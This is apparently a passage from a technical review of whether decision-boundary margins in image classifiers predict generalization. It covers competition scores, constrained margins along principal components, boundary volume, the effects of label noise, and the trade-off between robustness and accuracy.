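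Jiang, Foret and colleagues chose the score to identify measures that are "causally informative". The score rules out confounding by any one hyperparameter, since holding that hyperparameter fixed would lower it. But for practical reasons the calculation usually holds only a few hyperparameters fixed, so several acting together could still confound it. The score also compares networks without changing their margins to test the effect.

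### How hidden margins scored

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which doesn't use margins. It multiplies the Davies–Bouldin index by the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The index compares the spread within each class to the distance between classes at a hidden layer. The blends are a variant of Mixup, a training technique that normally blends images from any two classes.

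They also entered two measures based on linearized hidden margins, normalized by the spread of the layer's activations. They measured these margins at Mixup blends of training images, or at copies augmented with contrast changes, flips and zoom, rather than at the training images themselves. Two networks can have similar margins at the training images but very different ones nearby, and new images are more likely to resemble these variations than to match training images exactly.

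Chuang and colleagues later tested their k-variance margins on the same eight tasks. These margins are divided by a measure of how loosely each class's activations cluster. The table shows scores multiplied by 100. The last two columns both use the median linearized margin at the first layer, but one normalizes it by the spread of activations, as in the original regression study, and the other by k-variance.

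| Task | Winner, no margins | Augmented margins | Mixup margins | Margins / spread | Margins / k-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first task | 0.0 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| SVHN | 32.1 | 44.6 | 47.3 | 36.9 | 44.6 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 31.8 | 47.2 | 43.2 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 15.9 | 22.8 | 34.6 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Flowers (final) | 44.0 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
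| Pets (final) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (final) | 9.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, second task (final) | 25.9 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 21.2 |
| Average of final four | 22.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Average of all eight | 21.4 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The winner was well ahead of every margin measure on the four tasks that decided the contest. But its lead over Mixup margins comes mostly from the Flowers task, and Mixup margins have a slightly higher average over all eight tasks. Hidden margins thus kept much of their predictive power in a test that removes simple confounding, although all the margin measures did badly on Flowers and almost failed on Fashion-MNIST.

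Measuring margins on altered images instead of the original training images seems to help, though there is little direct evidence. Natekar and Sharma report scores for plain hidden margins on only two tasks, 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 40.0 on SVHN. Augmented margins improved both scores, while Mixup margins improved only the SVHN score. On SVHN, margins on augmented images scored 44.6, while the network's loss on the same images scored only 6.6, so the margins contribute something beyond the augmentation.

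How well margins predict generalization depends on both the layer and the normalization. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, raw output margins had an average score of 5.3 over the eight tasks, and spectrally normalized output margins only 2.4. Linearized margins at the first layer averaged 11.6 without normalization and about 17 when normalized by either k-variance or the spread of activations. A theorem supports using k-variance, but on average it predicted no better than the spread of activations, which is a simpler measure.

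Chuang and colleagues report that their margins beat the older ones on six of the eight tasks. That count compares the best of their four variants with the best older margin on each task. The best variant changes from task to task, and no one could tell which layer to use without test data. On the first CIFAR-10 task, k-variance margins scored 40.9 at a deep layer and 18.0 at the first layer. On CINIC-10 with batch normalization, they scored 6.5 at the deep layer and 30.6 at the first.

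In a version of the winning measure, they also replaced the clustering index with a k-variance margin. The new combination won on five tasks, once by only 0.02 points, but scored 4.9 on Flowers, compared with 44.0 for the original. Because k-variance also measures clustering, the comparison can't separate the benefit of large margins from that of compact classes.

### Setting the margin directly

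Testing whether margins explain generalization requires changing them deliberately. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) did this for normalized output margins, dividing each output margin by the length of the input and the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

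Their method fixes each part of this ratio:

1. Rescale every training input to the same length.
2. Train the network to give the correct class a score of α and every other class a score of 0. A perfect fit then has an output margin of exactly α on every example.
3. After each training step, rescale every layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm.

Bartlett and colleagues had compared networks trained on true and random labels to show that harder tasks lead to smaller normalized margins. Farhang and colleagues revisited this comparison with five-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Without constraints on the weights, the network trained on true labels again had the larger spectrally normalized margins.

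The researchers then fixed the Frobenius norms and set α to 1 for the true labels and 100 for the random ones. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalized margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, chance level for ten digits, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels. They created this difference in margins by requiring a much larger margin for one network, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary training would do. But it does show that a large normalized output margin isn't enough for good generalization.

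In a second experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained two identical two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin. One was also trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. On the 500 shared images, both networks had normalized margins of around 0.63, with nearly overlapping distributions. Test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

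A bound that holds for all networks of this kind and depends only on the 500 shared images and these margins must give both twins nearly the same value. That value must be at least 65% to cover the worse twin's errors, so the bound can't explain why the better twin makes only 19% errors. Like Nagarajan and Kolter's objection, this shows why a theory needs to take into account how training selects one network among the many that fit the data.

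Farhang and colleagues ran a third experiment without the extra random labels, which make these twins unusual. They drew weights at random until a network correctly classified five images of the digits 0 and 1, then trained another network to reproduce its outputs on those images almost exactly. They made 1,000 such pairs at each of several network widths. At some widths, average test accuracy differed clearly between the two methods even though the margins matched. Similar differences appeared for other pairs of digits and for dogs and ships in CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that the methods' implicit biases may be responsible.

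### When larger margins did help

The same paper also found that raising normalized output margins can improve generalization. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 digits in three ways, varying the size of the initial weights, the target margin, or the normalized margin using the full method. Test accuracy rose with the normalized margin in each case. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of weight norms, the three curves nearly coincided.

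They explain this with a simplified model that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with randomly drawn weights. If such a network fits its training examples with margin γ, its output on a new image is γ times a fixed signal, plus random noise whose size doesn't depend on γ. A larger margin therefore makes the signal stronger relative to the noise. Averaging the outputs of m networks does too, because it divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. According to the model, averaging four networks should help as much as doubling the margin.

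In experiments on telling odd from even digits, averages of many networks with small margins were as accurate as single networks with large margins, which agreed with the model. The model also implies that increasing γ eventually stops helping, because once the noise is small compared with the signal, further increases hardly change any prediction.

The positive and negative results are compatible. The normalized output margin can control how much randomness remains in the predictions when the training procedure is fixed and the data are correctly labelled, but networks with equal margins can generalize very differently if they were trained with different procedures or on different data. All of this evidence concerns output margins, mostly in small fully connected networks trained on at most 1,500 images. None of the experiments set a hidden or input margin.

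### Measures that change when accuracy doesn't

A measure that explains generalization should stay roughly the same when a change in training doesn't affect test error. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are too fragile to meet this standard. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Fashion-MNIST and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate.

Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route from input to output. They tested it both alone and divided by the output margin. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a common optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate tenfold, it started between 100,000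 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. The test error barely differed between the three settings.

The measures also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. With gradient descent, the path norm and its ratio to the margin slowly fell. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1, and the ratio rose with it. Zhang and Louis suggest that training keeps increasing the scale of the scores after the network has fitted its data, and that Adam increases it more than gradient descent does.

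The only margin in these main experiments is the output margin that divides the path norm. Since the ratio followed the path norm closely, the results show that dividing by an output margin doesn't make an unstable norm stable. They are much weaker evidence that margins are unstable. Zhang and Louis also prove that, for networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights, two different training schedules can produce the same classifier at every step with weights of very different sizes. Measures based on weight norms can then differ by orders of magnitude even though the decision boundaries, and therefore the input margins, are identical.

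Stability alone doesn't make a measure a good predictor of test error either. Zhang and Louis found that one well-regarded PAC-Bayesian measure was less sensitive to training settings, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differ widely. Four tasks in the 2020 competition varied the learning rate, but none varied the optimizer, the other change that made the path norm unstable.

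### Predictions for altered images

Most of these tests use new images from the same source as the training data. In a February 2026 benchmark, Nakai and colleagues instead tested networks under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes and task stay the same. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions of its test images.

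The margin measures were again based on output margins. One was the inverse of the 10th-percentile margin, and the other was the size of the weight vector divided by that margin. Results for norm and margin measures were mixed, while sharpness measures more often correlated positively with the generalization gap on both ordinary and altered images.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap on altered images, to 1, for the one with the largest. Choosing at random averaged 0.394. The best measure, a form of sharpness, averaged 0.132, and the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input averaged 0.135. Choosing by accuracy on held-out ordinary images averaged 0.178, so these two measures did only modestly better, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The comparison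 included only networks with very low training loss, and the researchers hadn't fixed that cut-off in advance. A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on altered images.

The success of the input gradient is interesting because of its connection to input margins. With two classes and output margin m, the length of the loss gradient is

‖∇m‖ / (1 + e^m),

where ∇m is the gradient of the output margin with respect to the input. This is small when the output margin is large or changes slowly with the input. The same two conditions make the linearized input margin, m/‖∇m‖, large. In the 2019 study, too, a measure based on the input gradient had a conditional mutual information of 0.043 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.005 for output margins and 0.054 for the best sharpness measure mentioned above. But the exponential gives the output margin far more weight in the loss gradient than in the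 linearized margin, so a small loss gradient may only mean that the network is very confident. It doesn't establish that the decision boundary is far away.

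## Do accurate networks sit far from their boundaries in input space?

Accurate networks mostly don't sit far from their boundaries, if distance means the ordinary input margin. Mouton and colleagues measured this margin for the 550 image classifiers of the 2020 competition, across eight tasks. For each network, they averaged the linearized input margin over 5,000 training images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. (Flowers and Pets have only 2,040 and 3,680 training images, so they used all of them.) They then compared how the networks ranked by average margin and by test accuracy. All the networks in a task had about the same, very low training loss, so ranking them by test accuracy is nearly the same as ranking them by generalization gap.

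Kendall's rank correlation between average margin and accuracy had a mean of 0.24 over the eight tasks. The network with the larger average margin was therefore the more accurate one in about 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation reached 0.68 on SVHN but was only 0.03 on the first CIFAR-10 task and slightly negative on Flowers and Fashion-MNIST.

When Mouton and colleagues used DeepFool, which comes closer to the true distance, the average correlation fell to 0.09 and four tasks had negative correlations. Errors in the linearized margin therefore don't explain the weak result. The linearized margin is computed from the scores and gradients at the image itself, which apparently contain some information about accuracy that the distance to the nearest boundary lacks.

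### Directions in which real images don't vary

Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the nearest boundary points. MNIST images have black pixels along their borders. Brightening those pixels can change a network's prediction, but it creates an image that the data source would never produce. The boundary may be very close in that direction, but no test image will cross it.

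Two classifiers can have the same test accuracy but very different input margins. Suppose two linear classifiers take two inputs, the second of which is zero in all real data, like a border pixel. Classifier A has the score x₁ and classifier B has the score x₁ + 10x₂, so they give the same score on every real example. At the point (2, 0), the decision boundary is 2 away for A but only 2/√101, or about 0.2, away for B.

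Photographs have no constant pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so some patterns, such as a fine checkerboard, rarely occur. Researchers often describe this as real images lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave this manifold. They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by using a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They altered test images until a network misclassified them, then searched, for each altered image, for the closest image that the program could have generated from the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the alterations must have been nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

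The result was similar on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. Its true manifold is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each image with a flat subspace through the 50 nearest neighbours. Their two measurements used about 4,400 altered letters and 3,800 altered digits.

Even a random change would be at nearly a right angle. EMNIST images have 784 pixels, so a step in a random direction from a 50-dimensional subspace would end about 97% of the step's length away from it. The result therefore shows that the changes that fool a network have little to do with how real digits vary, but not that they avoid those variations more than random changes would. The attack also let every pixel change by up to 0.3, which encourages changes to the background, although Stutz and colleagues report that other attacks and norms confirm their results.

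They then looked for errors on the manifold. For the letters, they changed properties such as position and slant instead of individual pixels. For real images, they used generative models that had learned how each class varies. Such errors exist but were much harder to find. On EMNIST, they involved recognizable changes such as removing the tail of an 8. Such an image could easily appear in a test set, so Stutz and colleagues count these errors as failures of generalization. On this view, test accuracy depends on distances along the manifold, while the input margin mostly measures distances away from it.

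They also searched for such errors in small photographs of faces (56 by 48 pixels), where the quality of the generative model limited the results. The manifold is even harder to locate for larger photographs.

### How to compute a constrained margin

Mouton and colleagues turned this argument into a measure. Their constrained margin is the distance to the boundary along the few directions in which the training images vary most. They compute it as follows:

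1. Find the principal components of the training images. The first is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.
2. Keep the first m components. To choose m, plot the variance along each component on a logarithmic scale and stop where the curve bends and flattens out.
3. Compute the linearized distance to the boundary with each rival class, using only the part of the gradient that lies along the m components.
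4. Move a quarter of the way to the nearest of these linearized boundaries.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range found in the dataset.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the scores stop getting closer or the distance hardly changes. The constrained margin is the straight-line distance from the original image to the final point.

Step 3 changes only the denominator of the linearized margin. Let p₁, …, p_m be the components, each of length 1, and let g = f_i − f_j. Every allowed change has the form

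δ = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + β_m p_m.

The components are at right angles, so the length of δ is √(β₁² + … + β_m²). Its effect on the linearized score is β₁(p₁·∇g) + … + β_m(p_m·∇g). This is the original problem again, with m coordinates instead of thousands, and the solution has the same form:

constrained linearized margin = |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖P(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖₂,

where the rows of the matrix P are the components.

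Suppose the score difference is 2, the gradient has length 5, and its dot products with two components are 0.3 and 0.4. The ordinary linearized margin is 2/5 = 0.4. The projected gradient has length 0.5, so the constrained margin is 2/0.5 = 4. Projection never lengthens the gradient, so the constrained margin is always at least as large as the ordinary one. Classifiers A and B, whose data vary only along x₁, both have a constrained margin of 2 at (2, 0), consistent with their equal accuracy.

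Steps 4 and 6 are essentially DeepFool with shorter steps. Clipping barely affects ordinary margins, because the nearest boundary is so close that pixel values rarely leave their range. Constrained boundaries are farther away, and here clipping raised the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.66, with most of the gain on Fashion-MNIST. Clipping acts on single pixels, so it can also push the point slightly out of the chosen subspace. The calculation takes one or two minutes per network on one GPU.

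### From 0.24 to 0.66

The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between average margin and test accuracy. Ordinary and hidden margins are linearized. The hidden margins use either the first hidden layer or the average over all layers, and both are normalized by the spread of activations.

| Task | Components kept | Constrained | Ordinary input | Hidden, first layer | Hidden, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
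| CIFAR-10, first task | 5 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 5 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flowers | 8 | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Pets | 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, second task | 5 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
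| Average | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

An average correlation of 0.66 means that constrained margins rank about 83% of pairs correctly. They did better than both kinds of hidden margin on six of the eight tasks, and they don't require choosing a layer or normalizing.

Most of the improvement comes from restricting the directions. With a single linearized step, constrained margins already had an average correlation of 0.58, and repeating the step added 0.08. Measuring distances more accurately thus helped constrained margins, although it had made ordinary margins worse predictors. We would expect this if accuracy is related to the distance along these few directions but not to the distance to the nearest boundary.

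Constrained margins also did well on the competition's own score, which holds training settings fixed. On the scale used earlier, they averaged 27.0 on the final four tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry. On all eight tasks, they averaged 28.2, compared with 4.1 for ordinary linearized input margins. Mouton and colleagues used the other four tasks to choose their rule for the number of components, so they didn't tune the method to the final four, which decided the contest.

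The principal components are computed from the images without the class labels. In photographs, the leading ones are typically broad patterns, such as overall brightness or a gradual change from top to bottom. On CIFAR-10, the constrained margin therefore probably measures how much of this kind of change it takes to switch the network's predicted class. Five straight directions are a crude model of a curved manifold, and Mouton and colleagues call the principal components a rough approximation, so it is surprising that the margin measured along them predicts accuracy so well.

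### Where constrained margins fail

If the explanation is right, margins along directions in which the data vary less should predict accuracy less well. Mouton and colleagues tested this on the first CIFAR-10 task and on CINIC-10 with batch normalization, using ten consecutive components at a time, such as components 1 to 10 or 100 to 109. The correlation with accuracy declined gradually for later components, and on CIFAR-10 it became negative. When they kept the leading components and added progressively more of the others, the correlation fell towards that of ordinary input margins.

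The average distance to the boundary also fell quickly after the first few groups of components. Mouton and colleagues suspect that the fragility of modern networks comes partly from nearby boundaries along roughly the 100th to 1,000th components. Beyond that range, DeepFool had trouble finding a boundary within the valid pixel values, so the results there are hard to interpret.

The constrained margin is clearly less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. On the first CIFAR-10 task, accuracy rose with the constrained margin among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the two groups followed separate trends, so a shallow and a deep network with the same margin could differ in accuracy. The same problem appeared in four other tasks, though it was much milder on Flowers. Other training settings caused no such split in the tasks where the method worked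 well.

The method nearly failed on CINIC-10 without batch normalization, where it did worse than ordinary input margins. Using more components improved predictions on this task, unlike on the other three used for development, but even the best number, 270, only raised the correlation to 0.4. Mouton and colleagues found no single training setting that explained the poor result. They note that no task had networks with large constrained margins and poor accuracy, or small constrained margins and good accuracy. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help generalization, even where it doesn't fully determine accuracy. They didn't deliberately change constrained margins, which would be necessary to test this.

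All eight tasks classify images, mostly small ones. The method also relies on variance to identify which directions matter. In text, where the inputs are discrete words, it isn't obvious what should replace principal components of pixel values.

### Close boundaries in many directions at once

In a November 2026 study, Paiton and colleagues tested whether the nearest boundary is only a rare thin spike that reaches towards the image. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the directions they had found.

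The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and four networks, two ResNet-50s and two much larger WideResNet-70s. One of each pair had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network as it learns.

In the ordinary ResNet-50, even the tenth direction led to a boundary within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. A change of this length, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by about one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Distances grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between those they had found. The researchers left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. For ordinary networks, this could be more than half of the directions, so the typical distance over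 all directions is probably larger.

The boundaries around these images must curve to be close in 50 directions. Moving parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, so if the nine boundaries between the predicted class and its rivals were flat, they would be close in at most nine such directions.

In the same study, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a test accuracy of 95.3% and its adversarially trained counterpart 90.8%. The table shows how many of 100 images that both networks classified correctly had an estimated input margin greater than a given distance.

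| Euclidean distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The median margin was just above 0.1 in the more accurate network and between 0.5 and 1 in the less accurate one. Margins can also differ widely between networks with nearly the same accuracy. One MNIST network reached 98.59% accuracy with ordinary training, and another reached 98.56% with adversarial training. About 2% of the correctly classified images had a margin above 2 in the first network, compared with 70% in the second.

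Architecture mattered much less. The two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had similar distances despite their different sizes. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had somewhat larger distances, as expected from its greater robustness. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points and found that the distances varied less between training runs than between images.

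These four networks show that high accuracy doesn't require large input margins, and that a change in training can make the margins several times larger without making a network more accurate. But four networks are too few to estimate a correlation, the margins were measured on test images rather than training images, and the evidence comes only from CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Distances one direction at a time

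The decision boundary can be far from an example in most directions and very close in a few. *Neural Expansion*, from October 2026, measures this distance, called the generalization interval, separately in each direction. To choose the directions, it ranks them by how strongly a small step along each one changes the last hidden layer's activation vector. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 directions had much effect on this vector.

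The paper compares a small MNIST network after 1 and 50 passes through the training data, using 50 images. After one pass, the intervals averaged about 7 in all directions. After 50, the average was about 11.5, but the intervals were shorter in the most sensitive directions. The input margin is the shortest interval over all directions, so it could easily have shrunk while the average grew.

Another measurement helps to explain why the distance to the nearest boundary is a poor guide to performance on new images. The five most sensitive directions often contained 80% to 95% of the loss gradient, which attacks follow, but typically only 20% to 40% of the difference between two real images. That is still far more than five random directions would contain, so real images also differ somewhat along the directions that matter for attacks.

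*Neural Expansion* then tests whether a straight path from a training image to a test image stays within one class. For small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 89% to 96% of the paths between a test image and training images of its predicted class stayed within one class, compared with 32% to 47% before training. These figures come from 100 test images per network. The share was also high for larger photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, though with only 20 test images per class.

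These observations don't establish that longer intervals cause better accuracy. Over ten passes through MNIST, the average interval and the test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99, but two quantities that both rise steadily during training will always be strongly correlated. The paper therefore includes an experiment that changes the intervals. It adds a random change to each training image, with a length equal to 8% of the image's own Euclidean length, and trains networks in three ways:

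- Control networks learn only from the original images.
- "Expand" networks also receive a penalty unless the correct class leads by at least 2.5 on the changed image.
- "Restrict" networks receive a penalty unless some wrong class leads by at least 2.5 on the changed image, while still learning the correct answer for the original.

The results are averages over three random starting points, with intervals measured on 200 pairs of training images from the same class. An interval of 1 means the path just reaches the other image.

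| Network | Training | Test accuracy (%) | Average interval | Paths staying in class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Control | 87.4 | 1.87 | 78.3 |
| | Expand | 89.0 | 1.94 | 81.2 |
| | Restrict | 75.2 | 1.50 | 60.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Control | 85.3 | 2.01 | 73.8 |
| | Expand | 86.4 | 2.04 | 74.3 |
| | Restrict | 77.9 | 1.49 | 54.3 |

Expanding the intervals raised accuracy by 1.7 and 1.1 points, and restricting them lowered it by 12.2 and 7.4 points. *Neural Expansion* interprets this as support for a causal role.

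The large drops are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Restricted networks had to learn wrong answers right next to the training images, which makes any task harder. On MNIST their training accuracy was only 73.9%, slightly below their test accuracy, so they had failed to learn the task and there was no generalization gap to explain. The gains are more interesting, but the intervals grew by only about 4% and 2%. Training on noisy copies of images could also improve accuracy in other ways, such as by speeding up learning in networks that were still far from the accuracy normally reached on MNIST.

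A theorem in the paper connects intervals to error by assuming that a path never returns to its class after leaving it. Under this assumption, a new example is misclassified exactly when it lies beyond the interval of the training example it belongs to, so longer intervals can only reduce errors. The assumption is strong. In the MNIST network above, about 11% of paths to test images ended in the same predicted class without staying in it throughout, and most of these must have left the class and come back.

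None of this tests the input margin, which is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. The experiment used random changes and paths between real images, and the boundary is usually much farther away in those directions.

### How much boundary lies nearby

In a March 2026 study, Burfitt and colleagues measure how much boundary there is in the region around the training images, without choosing any directions. This is like measuring the length of coastline within a map square. A simple boundary takes up less space than a twisted one.

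To estimate this boundary volume, they draw 100,000 random points near the training images and apply a one-step attack to each. The attack changes every pixel value by ε, usually 0.002 or 0.003, in the direction that increases the loss. The share of points whose class changes approximates the share of the region that lies within ε of a boundary. For small ε, this share is proportional to the boundary's volume, according to a classical formula by Hermann Weyl. They repeat the measurement near boundary points that lie on straight lines between training images of different classes.

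They trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the lowest volume and the highest accuracy occurred at a rate of about 0.3. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout.

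Fully connected networks had no such stable pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again lowest close to the best dropout rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes peaked. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and volume had several noisy peaks and dips.

Burfitt and colleagues conclude that better networks have smaller boundaries when the architecture suits the task. For convolutional networks, the agreement between datasets is encouraging, but the study varied only one training setting, and changing a single setting can make a measure and accuracy change together. For fully connected networks, the boundary volume is sometimes smallest and sometimes largest where accuracy is best, so nobody could use it to choose a network without already knowing the network's accuracy.

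Boundary volume also describes a different region from the input margin. It covers the space that random noise would reach, most of which lies well beyond the closest boundary points. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the random points differ from a training image by up to 0.05 in each colour value, so a typical point lies at a Euclidean distance of about 1.6. This is more than ten times the median margin in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50.

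### What wrong labels and noise do to margins

In some controlled settings, ordinary input margins do rise with accuracy. Theunissen and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using 11 widths for each type and three random starting points for each width. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Wider networks had lower error on held-out images and larger average input margins. Each family of networks varied only in width, so it was much more uniform than the competition's tasks, which mix several training settings.

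Theunissen and colleagues mainly wanted to see how bad training data affect margins. They trained one set of networks on clean data, a second with some labels replaced by random wrong ones, and a third with some images replaced by random noise but their labels kept. They corrupted 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples. For every network, they searched for the boundary point closest to each of 10,000 training images, which required about 8.9 million searches per dataset.

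Images with wrong labels had much smaller margins than correctly labelled images in the same network. The correctly labelled images also had clearly smaller margins than they did in networks trained on clean data.

This is largely because an image's margin can't exceed its distance to any image that the network puts in another class. Suppose someone relabels a handwritten 3 as an 8. Its nearest neighbours are still other 3s, but they now have a different label, so the network has to fit a boundary into the narrow space between them. Theunissen and colleagues confirmed that wrong labels sharply reduced the distance from many images to the nearest image of another class. In one of the widest MNIST networks, the correctly and wrongly labelled images with the smallest margins also tended to lie close to each other. This pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

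On MNIST, noise images had smaller margins than real images, even though they were at least 10 units from every other training image and so had room for large ones. Their margins were also all similar in size. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to push the boundary farther from such isolated points, but say they have no strong evidence for this.

Both kinds of corruption therefore lower the average margin, but on MNIST only the wrong labels noticeably increased the error on new images. Someone predicting generalization from the average margin would wrongly expect the networks trained with noise images to do worse too. On CIFAR-10 the noise images did increase the error, perhaps because they lay closer to the real images.

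Average margins are thus comparable only between networks whose training sets contain similar shares of such examples. Differences in these shares can't explain the weak correlations in the competition, because all the networks in a task were trained on the same data and Mouton and colleagues measured the same images for each. Theunissen and colleagues expect similar effects in natural datasets with overlapping classes or many unusual images, but they tested only artificial corruption of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

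## Why a network can be accurate and still close to its boundary

An accurate network can have training examples close to its decision boundary for two reasons. The classes may be so close together that every accurate classifier has small input margins, or they may be far apart and training may still place the boundary near the examples. Making the network more robust has to reduce its accuracy in the first case, but a better training method could provide both in the second.

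### Classes that leave no room

Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, and each number equals 0.05 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any single number matches the label only 52% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.05. No classifier makes fewer errors on these data than one that predicts the label from the sign of the average, which is wrong only when the noise is more than five standard deviations off, about 3 times in ten million.

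This classifier's decision boundary is where the numbers add up to zero. By the formula for linear classifiers, an input's Euclidean distance to the boundary is the absolute value of its sum divided by √10,000. This distance is typically 5, while the inputs have a length of about 100. Shifting every number in a typical input by 0.05 towards the other class, a twentieth of the noise, is enough to reach the boundary.

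A better classifier wouldn't help, because if an attacker shifts every number by 0.05 in this way, both classes become the same pure noise and no classifier can do better than guessing. A random change of the same length typically moves the average by only 0.0005, a hundredth of what is needed. Test accuracy is excellent because random noise mostly cancels out, but the input margin is small because all 10,000 weak signals add up in one direction.

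Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used data of this kind to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). They added a coordinate that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, say 95%. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 per coordinate can alter its prediction. A classifier that averages the weak coordinates is right more than 99% of the time, but a small shift in the input can make it wrong.

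Their theorem covers every possible classifier. Let η be the signal in each weak coordinate (0.05 above), and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 2η. Then a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% accuracy can have at most 19%.

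In the proof, an attacker takes an example labelled +1 whose strong coordinate is correct and shifts its weak coordinates until they look like those of the other class. The result is indistinguishable from an ordinary example labelled −1 whose strong coordinate is wrong. A very accurate classifier must label such ordinary examples −1, so it gets the attacked example wrong. Examples with a correct strong coordinate are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. More training data wouldn't change this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

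### How much room real images leave

Early measurements seemed to fit this picture. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that more accurate networks were generally less robust. But the networks had different architectures, so the comparison can't establish that the classes made the trade-off unavoidable.

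In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class, using the maximum norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images, which is the largest margin that both images of the closest pair could have.

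| Dataset | Usual attack size | Training to training | Test to training | Room for a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
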